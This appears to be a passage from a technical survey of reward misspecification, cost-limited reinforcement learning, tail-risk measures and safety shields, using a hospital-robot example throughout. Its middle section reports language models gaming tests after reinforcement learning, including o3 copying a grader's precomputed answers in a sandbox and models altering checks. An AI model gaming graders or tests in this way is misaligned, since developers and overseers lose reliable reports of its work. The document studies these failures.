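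The researchers trained policies on each proxy and evaluated them on the true reward. They mainly varied network size, increasing it by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In five of the nine pairs, larger networks led to lower true reward. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, which the researchers call a phase transition. Three of these phase transitions occurred in traffic simulations and one in the pandemic simulation.

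One of the traffic tasks shows such a jump. Cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The policy controls some of the cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the others. The true reward favours short average commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed, which sounds nearly the same. Small networks learned to merge and slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge.

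An invented example shows how this raises the proxy reward. If twenty cars share the road at 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If one of them stops on the ramp and the other nineteen speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the person in the stopped car never finishes their commute.

For a later test, the researchers collected 23 policies of different sizes for this task whose quality was clear enough to label. One researcher labelled 7 of them as problematic, based on their true reward relative to the others. This proportion depends on which sizes they trained and leaves out ambiguous policies, so it is not a general failure rate.

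This was the only task in which the proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated across episodes, so a careful engineer might have noticed the flaw. In most of the other tasks, the two rewards were clearly positively correlated, even for fully trained policies, and true reward could still fall. A high correlation, such as the 0.87 that the Stanford students reached with their revised reward, is therefore weak evidence that more training won't lower the true reward.

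The other three components got smaller tests, each in one environment:

| What increased | Where | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Five of the nine pairs | Rose | Fell |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
| Precision of actions | Traffic | Stayed about the same | Fell |
| Quality of observations | Pandemic | Stayed about the same | Fell slightly |

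Measuring optimization strength by the proxy reward would have missed the changes in the last two rows, because the proxy reward hardly moved. The same flaw can also have different effects depending on which component of optimization strength increases. In Riverraid, a proxy that penalized jerky movement too lightly did no harm as the network grew, but more training steps on what seems to be the same proxy eventually lowered the true reward.

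Stronger optimization sometimes improved the true reward. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their score. The count of five also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. That counted as a failure because the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, though a patient with good insurance might have considered it a success.

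A sudden fall is hard to anticipate from the behaviour of smaller networks, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a small, trusted policy. On the merging task, the three detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The detectors did better on some other tasks, but each scored below 60 per cent on at least one of the five.

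The experiments varied optimization strength against flawed rewards, but people wrote those rewards and there was no safety shield. The results are good evidence that a stronger optimizer can turn a tolerable flaw into a serious one. We can't infer from them how often this happens with rewards written by a language model, or what a shield would have stopped.

### Why true reward can rise and then fall

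Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. To see how it works in an MDP, one first describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

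The expected return is then a weighted sum of these visit frequencies, with the rewards as weights:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

This turns every policy into a point in space and every reward into a direction. The further a policy's point lies in the direction of the reward, the higher its return. The points of all possible policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The faces exist because no visit frequency can be negative. When a policy reaches a face, it has completely stopped taking some action in some state.

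With two states and two actions, the polytope is a flat polygon that can be drawn on paper. Suppose the proxy reward points north and the true reward points northwest, 45 degrees away. Training starts near the middle of the polygon and moves north, because that raises the proxy fastest. Each centimetre adds 1 to the proxy and about 0.7 to the true reward, so the proxy looks reliable at this stage.

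Then the path meets the edge of the polygon, which slopes upward to the east at 30 degrees. The path can't continue north, but it can still gain some proxy reward by following the edge up and east. Each centimetre along the edge adds 0.5 to the proxy but lowers the true reward by about 0.26, because it takes the policy away from the northwest. The true reward falls only because the path has turned, since neither reward function has changed.

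If the proxy had been more accurate, with the true reward pointing only 20 degrees to the left of north, the true reward would have kept rising along the edge, by about 0.17 per centimetre. The threshold is the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the edge, which is 30 degrees here. The true reward falls along the edge when it points more than that angle away from the proxy, on the side the path turns away from.

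But the path may turn again. The polygon has no dents, so the next edge must be flatter, perhaps sloping upward at only 10 degrees. The proxy now gains 0.17 per centimetre, and the true reward at 20 degrees loses 0.17. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. Each new face therefore carries a greater risk that the true reward will fall, so more optimization makes a fall more likely but not inevitable.

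The polytope picture covers only one part of optimization strength, which is how far training moves along the steepest path. A finer brake or a new sensor adds actions or states, which changes the shape of the polytope. That fits the uneven results in Pan and colleagues' experiments but doesn't predict them. Real training algorithms also follow the steepest path only roughly.

To see how common such falls are, the researchers generated small artificial MDPs, including grid worlds and random ones, and drew the true rewards at random. They made proxies by mixing each true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. They controlled optimization strength by gradually reducing a bonus for choosing randomly, and also tried a second method. In 19.3 per cent of about 30,000 runs, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. The share could be higher or lower for reward programs written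 by a language model, because their errors are not random.

Safety constraints fit the same geometry, although Karwowski and colleagues did not study them. A cost limit adds another flat wall to the polytope, because expected cost is also a weighted sum of visit frequencies. A shield that blocks an action in some state holds the visit frequency of that state-action pair at zero, which confines the policy to a face of the polytope. The path can turn at a safety constraint as at any other wall, with the same risk that the true reward will fall.

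### Stopping before the fall

If the trouble starts at a turn, one can try to stop there. The early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues needs an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the true reward. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \dots$ and should stop at the first $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

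The left side is the next step's proxy gain per unit of distance. On the right, $M$ removes the part of the reward that no choice of policy can affect. In the polygon, $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is 1. With a bound of 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71, so training stops at the first edge, where the gain drops to 0.5. With a bound of 20 degrees, the threshold is 0.34, so training follows the first edge and stops at the second.

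The rule guarantees that no true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy decreases before the stopping point. If the proxy gains also diminish along the path, as they do under steepest ascent, this is the best worst-case stopping point on that path. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and the rule requires the visit frequencies, which would have to be estimated in a large environment.

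The critical assumption is that the real angle is no larger than $\theta$. If it is larger, the rule may offer no protection, while setting $\theta$ too high only makes training stop sooner than necessary.

In the experiments, where the researchers had generated both rewards themselves, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward. But it stopped training so early that it gave up, on average, between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the environment. This happened because the rule guards against a fall in any possible true reward within the angle, and most of those rewards would have kept rising.

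Nobody knows the angle for a freshly generated reward program in advance. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with an expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. At the hospital, that would mean having people rate the behaviour of many policies, which is the kind of work machine-written rewards were supposed to avoid.

### Exploit rates in language models

In more recent measurements, the language model is the policy that training optimizes, and it doesn't write the reward. Companies often finish training such models with reinforcement learning, so researchers can count how often a model cheats on a task before and after that stage.

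In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, with a reward from a neural network trained on human preferences. In the coding task, a model could write a general solution or game the visible tests by copying in the expected outputs or altering the checks. GPT-4 judged which it had done. Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests 3.8 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning and 56.9 per cent afterwards. The other two models changed by similar amounts.

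The model also became better at programming. Its success rate on hidden tests rose from 31.6 to 37.1 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have missed the gaming. The researchers also trained a version with weaker optimization, using a KL penalty like the Stanford project's. Gaming fell to 43.7 per cent and success to 34.8 per cent. Because each comparison starts from the same model, this is fairly direct evidence that reinforcement learning on a flawed reward caused the gaming. But it covers only small models and relies on an automated judge.

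A comparison of the large models that people use would apply more widely. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 of them, all from 2024 or 2025, on tasks such as searching logs, cleaning data and speeding up a program. Each model worked in a sandbox with a command line, where it could find shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. It found a file with the grader's precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, while the honest method takes about eight.

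DeepSeek-V3 exploited such shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent (10.0 to 18.5). The difference is too large to be chance. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, as Thaman acknowledges, because everything else about the later training also differed. It covers only two finished models, so it can't show how exploits increase as training increases. The design implies only about 275 scored attempts per model, so V3's rate of 0.6 per cent is roughly two exploits, compared with about 38 for R1-Zero. The paper also gives V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 per cent for each of the four task families. Those can't be simple shares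 of attempts, because a single exploit in about 70 attempts per family would be more than 1 per cent.

Other companies' models show a similar but less clear pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9 per cent, and its four models with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning ranged from 6.8 to 11.8 per cent. Capability alone does not explain the pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks of any model, 88.5 per cent, with no recorded exploits, while o3 completed 87.9 per cent with an exploit rate of 11.8 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5's training also included reinforcement learning, so what that training rewarded probably matters as much as the amount.

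Models that avoided shortcuts on easy tasks did not always avoid them on harder ones. Thaman lengthened the honest solution from a median of 12 steps to 23 and left the shortcuts unchanged. All 13 models then took shortcuts more often, with the rate rising from zero to 1.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 per cent for R1-Zero. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be reliable alone, but a rise in every model is harder to attribute to chance.

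All these rates depend heavily on the tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats similar reports of models exploiting their tests as examples under particular conditions, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is. Thaman's results give a reason for that caution. Moving the grader out of reach, hiding its files and checking intermediate steps cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in how many tasks the models completed. Like a shield, these barriers sit outside the model and don't change its training. But the models encountered them only after training, so the result doesn't show what would happen if reinforcement learning continued with the barriers in place.

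## Why policies spend their whole cost limit

Thaman added the barriers only after training. A cost limit applies during training, so the policy can adapt to it. In constrained optimization, if more cost would bring more reward, the best policy incurs exactly as much expected cost as the limit allows. A hospital robot limited to an average of 0.1 collisions per episode would therefore approach that rate as training improves it, even if moving slightly slower would prevent every collision.

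### The price of a unit of cost

The adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the cost comes from an expression called the Lagrangian, which combines the reward with the difference between the cost and the limit:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) explains why solving this is the same as maximizing the reward within the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ can grow without bound and the expression falls to minus infinity, so that policy cannot be optimal. If a policy is within the limit, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward.

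At the solution, the policy $\pi^*$ and the weight $\lambda^*$ satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi^*) - d\big) = 0$$

At least one of the two factors must be zero. The weight $\lambda^*$ is the extra reward that one more unit of allowed cost would make possible. If $\lambda^*$ is positive, the other factor must be zero, so the expected cost equals the limit.

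The same conclusion follows without multipliers. Suppose the limit is 25, one policy has an expected cost of 15, and a second policy earns more reward at an expected cost of 65. If the robot picks between them at random before each episode, with a one in five chance of using the second, its expected cost is $0.8 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 65 = 25$. This is within the limit, and the expected reward is higher than the first policy's, so the first policy is not the best one permitted.

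*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proves the general version. It calls a problem "tempting" if some policy earns more reward than the best permitted one. In every tempting problem, the best permitted policy's expected cost equals the limit if policies may make this kind of random choice.

The limit stays partly unspent if the problem is not tempting, meaning that the policy with the highest reward already costs less than the limit, for example because the safest corridor is also the quickest. A policy that cannot choose at random may also have to leave some of the limit unused, because nothing it can do costs exactly the limit. A weakly trained policy may stay far below the limit because it has not yet learned the rewarding behaviour that costs more.

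### Two routes and a limit of 25

Suppose the hospital counts one unit of cost for every second that the robot spends within half a metre of a person, and sets a limit of 25 per trip. A fast route through the waiting room gives a reward of 10 and costs 40. A slow route around it gives a reward of 6 and costs 5. If the robot takes the fast route with probability $p$, its expected cost reaches the limit when

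$$40p + 5(1-p) = 25, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \tfrac{4}{7}$$

The expected reward is then about 8.29, and no permitted policy does better. The Lagrange multiplier for the cost limit is $\lambda^* = (10-6)/(40-5) \approx 0.11$. Subtracting $\lambda^*$ times each route's cost from its reward leaves about 5.43 for both routes, so only the limit determines how often the robot takes each.

A weak optimizer that finds only the slow route produces a robot with a cost of 5. A stronger one finds the waiting room and produces a robot with an expected cost of 25. The named harm is five times as large, yet both robots satisfy the constraint. The stronger robot satisfies it only on average, because 57 per cent of its trips have a cost of 40.

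If a language model rewrites the reward program so that the fast route gives 100 instead of 10, the optimal policy under the cost limit still takes the fast route on four trips in seven, because $\lambda^*$ rises to about 2.69 and cancels the change. With a fixed penalty of 0.2 per unit of cost and no limit, the rewrite would change the robot's behavior. Under the original reward, the slow route is worth 5 after the penalty and the fast route 2, so the robot always takes the slow route. Under the new reward, the fast route is worth 92, so the robot always takes the fast route through the waiting room. A cost limit therefore protects against the scaling errors that language models make in reward programs.

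But the constrained optimum also stays the same if the fast route's reward falls to 6.01. The robot then incurs 20 extra units of expected cost for less than a hundredth of a point, because the constraint doesn't penalize cost below the limit. The fixed penalty would have kept it on the slow route. If that small advantage is itself an error in the reward program, the hospital gains nothing from the extra 20 seconds the robot spends brushing past people.

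### No margin for error

A policy at the limit has no room for mistakes in the cost estimate. If the robot's sensors miss one in six of the seconds it spends near people, a measured cost of 25 is really 30. The same error raises the slow robot's cost from 5 to 6, which is still well under the limit. Changes in the environment have a similar effect. If the waiting room gets busier and the fast route's cost rises to 50, the stronger robot's average rises to about 31, while the slow robot's cost stays at 5.

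Any policy that earns more reward than the constrained optimum must exceed the cost limit, since otherwise it would be the optimum. So if an error makes the robot earn more reward than that optimum, its cost must be over the limit. A developer who monitors only the reward would mistake this for an improvement.

Liu and colleagues tested how easily this happens by making small changes to what simulated robots observed. The tasks had hand-designed rewards and a cost limit. In one, a car earned reward for speed and incurred a cost whenever it drove too fast or left its track. A policy trained with the Lagrangian method earned 561 points at an average cost of 0.16. When the researchers chose the observation changes that would most increase its reward, the reward rose to 625 and the cost to 184.

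These were worst-case changes, computed with knowledge of the policy, so they do not show the effect of ordinary sensor noise. The policy's normal cost was close to zero, so the result does not directly test a policy that uses its whole cost limit. The result more likely arose because the car had learned to drive just below the speed threshold, where a small error is enough to push it over.

Training against such disturbances kept the cost at 0.04 under the same kind of attack but lowered the car's normal reward by 11 per cent, to 498. In a task where the car had to circle inside a safe region, the reduction was 39 per cent. Keeping a safety margin can therefore reduce reward substantially, and a policy optimized only for reward within the limit has no incentive to keep one.

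### What an average can hide

The two-route robot meets a limit of 25 while most of its trips cost 40. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how large this gap is for standard algorithms. Alongside the mean cost they report the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst episodes. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, sorted the costs from lowest to highest, and averaged the top ten:

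$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}$$

A policy is called tail-safe if its CVaR is within the cost limit. For example, a policy with no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10 but a CVaR of 100.

Their first tests used three navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used simulator, in which a simple robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25. The researchers tested five algorithms that constrain the mean cost. Three of them adjust $\lambda$ as described above, while CPO and FOCOPS build the constraint into each policy update in other ways. Some of the results were:

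| Algorithm | Task | Reward | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |

No policy was tail-safe. Across all the tests, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

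Only CPO's policy fits the paper's title, though, because all the others also exceeded the limit on average. Complementary slackness describes the exact optimum, and adjusting $\lambda$ while training a neural network does not guarantee that the policy reaches it. On simulated running tasks with the same limit, SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost ranged from 1.6 to 308. The study is good evidence that mean cost is a poor guide to the worst episodes, but it does not show policies settling exactly at the limit. It also used the benchmark's own rewards and did not compare weaker with stronger optimization, so the claim that stronger optimizers use more of the limit still depends on the derivation.

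### When the worst episodes can be controlled

Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1, and none of the 17 settings they evaluated was tail-safe. The first kind penalized cost according to the worst recent episodes, the second predicted the worst outcomes of each action, the third gave the policy its remaining allowance as an input, and the fourth switched the policy to avoiding danger whenever safety looked doubtful. As the pressure to reduce cost increased, the reward fell towards zero, while the CVaR stayed above about 130 and often rose.

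Results were better on the running tasks, where the robots incurred cost for exceeding a speed threshold. Several methods reached high reward with a safe tail there, including the researchers' own method, OQ-SAC, which penalizes the average of the worst quarter of predicted future costs. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four running tasks and on none of the four navigation tasks they tried.

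Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, one of the running tasks, all of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within the limit, and their median reward was 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned high reward, but only 7 per cent of episodes were safe.

In the two-route example, the robot must choose one route for the whole trip, so every trip costs either 5 or 40. Suppose instead that it can drive fast for four sevenths of the way and then slow down, and that cost and reward build up evenly. Each trip then costs exactly 25 and earns 8.29. The average is the same as before, but no trip exceeds the limit.

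A small experiment that varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 fits this explanation only in part. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while the CVaR rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With two hazards, the policy earned almost no reward and 94 per cent of its episodes were within the limit, yet the CVaR was 116, so the six remaining episodes must have averaged a cost of at least 177. Each setting had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the pattern. In the main experiments, the tasks with a controllable tail were all running tasks and the rest were all navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two groups could be responsible.

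Even a complete list of episode costs doesn't show when each cost occurred within its episode. Twenty separate seconds near people over a long trip may bother nobody, but twenty seconds in a row pressed against a patient's wheelchair would bother the patient. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, therefore measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. They take the highest share in each batch of training episodes, then average these values over all batches or over only the worst tenth.

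In one test environment, an agent had to get close to a point inside a forbidden region, with a cost limit of 5. After training, the SAC-Lagrangian policy had a cost of 3.3 per episode and the TRPO-Lagrangian policy 9.4. But in the last third of training, SAC-Lagrangian's longest unsafe stretches took up 43 per cent of an episode in the worst tenth of batches, compared with 22 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian was still unsafe, since its agent drove straight through the forbidden region, so the length of the worst stretch is useful only alongside the total cost.

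### Limits on the worst episodes

All the remedies give up some reward. For the robot that must choose one route per trip, the best policies under different rules are:

| Rule | Trips by the fast route | Expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 57.1% | 25 | 8.29 |
| Average cost at most 10 | 14.3% | 10 | 6.57 |
| Average of the worst tenth at most 25 | 5.7% | 7 | 6.23 |
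| At most 5% of trips above 25 | 5.0% | 6.75 | 6.20 |
| Every trip at most 25 | None | 5 | 6.00 |

The optimizer uses the full allowance under each of the first four rules. With a limit on the worst tenth, the robot still goes as far as the rule permits, but what the rule permits is safer. Under the last rule, 20 units go unused only because neither route has a cost between 5 and 25. If the hospital opened a corridor with a reward of 7 and a cost of 24, the robot would take it on every trip.

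Limits or penalties on the tail have had mixed results. Tetteh and Fleming tested WCSAC, an established method that penalizes a predicted CVaR. On HalfCheetah, it was tail-safe in every run, with a reward of 2,756. On Ant, it was also tail-safe, but its reward was −683, compared with 2,656 for OQ-SAC. On the other two running tasks, its average CVaR was above the limit. It is also unclear how much OQ-SAC's focus on the worst outcomes helps, because a version that penalized the mean predicted cost was just as safe on the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it.

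A different kind of remedy is to limit the share of bad cases. When Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) retrain language models in *Beyond Average Safety*, they let at most a chosen fraction of safety examples get worse by more than a set amount. They prove with a short construction that a limit on the mean cannot enforce this. For instance, if the mean cost may be as high as 25, almost 62.5 per cent of cases can exceed 40, as long as the rest have zero cost. They also suggest a buffer for estimation errors, which provides the margin that a policy at the limit lacks.

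A limit on the share of bad cases does not restrict how bad they are. The robot that takes the fast route on one trip in twenty would still satisfy the rule if that route had a cost of 4,000. A CVaR limit would forbid almost all of those trips.

### Limits that follow the remaining budget

A stricter rule is that no episode may exceed the limit. To follow this rule well, a policy needs some record of the cost so far. Sootla and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state. It starts at $d$ and shrinks with each cost, and once it is negative, a large penalty replaces the task's own reward or cost. A robot can then learn to drive quickly while it has plenty of budget left and carefully when it has little.

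In practice the penalty has to be finite, so a policy may still exceed the cost limit. A version of this method was one of the four constraint types that failed for Tetteh and Fleming on PointGoal1. They tried only four settings on one difficult task, so this does not show that the method fails in general.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study the strictest version, in which the total so far may never exceed the budget $B$ at any step:

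$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\Big[\text{for every } k, \; \textstyle\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B\Big] = 1$$

If costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the total for each episode. The two rules differ when costs can be negative, as with fuel. A car that refuels at the end of its journey may have an acceptable total even if it ran out of fuel on the way.

The strictness also makes the problem harder to solve. McMahan and Zhu show that it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. The knapsack problem, a standard hard problem, is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Here, an action's reward is an item's value, and its cost is the item's weight. With two or more kinds of cost, even finding any policy that satisfies the limits is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for all cases. Fast algorithms exist for problems where costs have few digits,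 and for some others if the policy may exceed the budget slightly.

Ending an episode when the budget runs out does not have the same effect. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies budgets that apply within each episode. McMahan and Zhu object that in this setup the agent keeps the reward it earned before the violation, so it can benefit from unsafe actions. A hospital robot trained this way might rush through as many deliveries as possible before its budget ran out.

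One can also put the remaining budget into a shield. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides what is left by the number of steps still to go. If $C_t$ is the cost so far in an episode of $T$ steps, the highest cost allowed in the next step is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The shield lowers this threshold further in dense or changing traffic and replaces any action above it. With a budget of 25 for 100 steps, the threshold starts at about 0.25. If the robot has spent 20 after half the trip, the threshold is 0.1. No step can cost more than what remains, so the total stays within the budget, provided that the shield estimates costs correctly and always has a cheap enough fallback action.

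In four simulated driving tasks, this shield reduced a trained policy's average collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. The baseline was the same policy without a shield, so the comparison cannot show whether a threshold based on the budget works better than a constant one. Some of the numbers also look unreliable, because the detailed results give almost the same standard deviations for collision rate, proximity risk and distance, which are different quantities, and the same digits recur in some of the averages.

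Tomashevskiy added the shield after training, so the policy could not adapt to it. If each violation adds exactly 1 to the cost, the basic formula blocks every violation for roughly the first three quarters of a 100-step trip. If the budget is still unused at that point, the formula allows a violation at every remaining step. A policy trained with this shield could learn to wait and then use nearly the whole budget on consecutive steps. Nobody has reported this in an experiment, but a strongly optimized policy would have an incentive to do it whenever violations increase its reward.

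In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) estimate the lowest expected future cost that would still be achievable after each action, and remove the action if this exceeds the budget. They point out that subtracting actual costs from the budget does not work when outcomes are random. Suppose an action costs either 0 or 30 with equal chance. Its expected cost of 15 fits a budget of 25, but if it costs 30, the budget becomes negative and no action is permitted. Their method therefore updates a different quantity in random environments. The permitted actions depend only on costs, so they would not need to be recomputed if a language model rewrote the reward program.

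### Tightened limits

The simplest remedy is to train with a lower limit than the one that matters. Tetteh and Fleming trained two Lagrangian algorithms on HalfCheetah and Hopper with internal limits of 25, 10 and 5, and tested the policies against a CVaR of 25. On HalfCheetah, SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe at an internal limit of 10 but earned 1,693 points, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868. PPO-Lagrangian was not tail-safe there at any limit. On Hopper, both algorithms were tail-safe at an internal limit of 5, and both earned more than OQ-SAC. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might not be tail-safe.

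Tightening the limit provides a margin and needs no new algorithm, but someone has to choose how tight to make it. For the two routes, an average limit of 7 gives the same policy as a limit of 25 on the worst tenth of trips, but finding the 7 requires knowing the cost of both routes in advance. Under an average limit of 10, which looks cautious, the policy still sends one trip in seven through the waiting room. McMahan and Zhu show that lowering an average limit until every episode stays within the budget can sacrifice an arbitrarily large amount of reward.

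The limit can also change during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) describes two algorithms that automatically adjust the starting budget to reduce violations while the policy is learning. A later overview in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) credits this approach with improving safe exploration. But the safety layer is no longer fixed, and the final policy still has a reason to spend its whole final budget.

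### Whether full spending is a fault

One can reply that a policy that uses its whole limit is doing what the designers asked. They accepted an expected cost of 25, and a robot that stopped at 5 would make fewer deliveries to achieve a reduction nobody had requested. If 25 is too high, the designers should have set a lower limit.

This reply is convincing when the designers would be content with the limit as an average, as they might be with electricity use. It is weaker when they set the limit as the most they could tolerate and expected the robot to stay well below it. Early tests can encourage that expectation, because a limit of 25 looks generous when a weakly trained robot has a cost of 5. The designers then discover only after stronger training that they have allowed a cost of 25. Before approving a limit, they should ask whether they would accept a robot that uses all of it, in the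 worst pattern the rule permits.

The reply also holds only if the extra cost brings a real benefit, which depends on the reward program. If the program is accurate, the robot's 20 additional seconds near people make deliveries faster, but if it is flawed, they may only earn points that mean nothing to the hospital. Even a carefully chosen cost limit doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't restrict harms that the cost function leaves out.

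Engineers can reduce the waste by keeping the limit and adding a small fixed penalty for each unit of cost. With a penalty of 0.2 and a limit of 25, the robot stays on the slow route when the fast one gives 6.01 or 10 points. When a rewritten program gives 100 points, the penalty is too small to matter, but the limit still keeps the expected cost at 25.

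## Policies that rely on the shield instead of learning to be safe

A cost limit doesn't stop the robot when it gets too close to someone, so it can only work by changing the policy. A shield corrects actions while the robot is running, so a policy can have a perfect safety record without having learned to avoid hazards. The hospital robot might go a year without a collision, then hit a trolley soon after a technician turns the shield off.

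A policy relies on its shield to the extent that it becomes less safe when the shield is off. If $V$ is the rate of named violations, then

$$\text{reliance}(\pi) = V_{\text{off}}(\pi) - V_{\text{on}}(\pi)$$

Measuring this takes two tests of the same finished policy, with no training in between.

How often a shield overrides a policy doesn't show how much the policy relies on it. An overcautious shield might correct a robot fifty times a trip even though none of the blocked actions would have caused a collision, so the robot hardly relies on it. Another robot might need only one correction per trip but hit the lift doors every time without it. A preemptive shield never overrides anything because it offers only safe actions, yet a policy can still rely on it completely.

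Reliance also differs from exploitation, in which the policy earns extra reward by triggering overrides. A robot that earns the same reward whether it brakes or the shield brakes for it is not exploiting the shield, but it may crash without the shield.

### Why a blocked action looks as good as a safe one

Suppose there is a trolley ahead, the policy proposes "faster" and the shield brakes instead. One common class of learning algorithms has to credit the proposal with the reward and the next state that the braking produced, as Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain. The long-run value of proposing $a$ in state $s$ is then

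$$Q(s,a) = r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,\phi(s,a))}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $V(s')$ now stands for the expected return from the next state. The proposal affects the right-hand side only through $\phi(s,a)$. If the shield turns "faster" into "brake", the two proposals have exactly the same value, and the reward gives the policy no reason to prefer the safe one.

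More training doesn't solve this, because equal values stay equal however precisely the algorithm estimates them. The policy's choice between the actions depends on what it learned elsewhere. If "faster" yields high reward in empty corridors, a neural network may carry that preference over to the corridor with the trolley, and no experience there will correct it.

Random exploration can make an unsafe proposal earn slightly more reward than a safe one. Suppose the shield caps the robot's speed at 1 metre per second near people, the reward is proportional to speed, and training adds random variation to each proposal with a standard deviation of 0.2. A robot that aims for 1 averages 0.92, because the variation sometimes slows it down but the shield stops it from going faster than 1. A robot that aims for 1.5 averages almost exactly 1. Training therefore pushes the proposal above the cap, and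 the robot would pass people at 1.5 metres per second if the shield were turned off.

With a preemptive shield, the algorithm never tries the blocked actions, so its network can only estimate their value by extrapolating from similar situations.

*Guided by Guardrails* (Guerrier, Soma and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this reliance inside a trained network. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a small arena with one obstacle, and a safety filter took over when the robot came too close to the obstacle. The reward included a penalty of 10 for collisions, but the filter kept the robot from experiencing it during training. After training, the network's estimate of future reward was high even for positions inside the obstacle, as long as the robot faced the goal. With the filter off, the robot drove straight through the obstacle.

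### Two-player Snake

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested reliance on the shield with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze. A player wins by eating all the apples of their own colour first, or by cutting off the other snake so that it crashes. If the two heads collide, the game is a tie.

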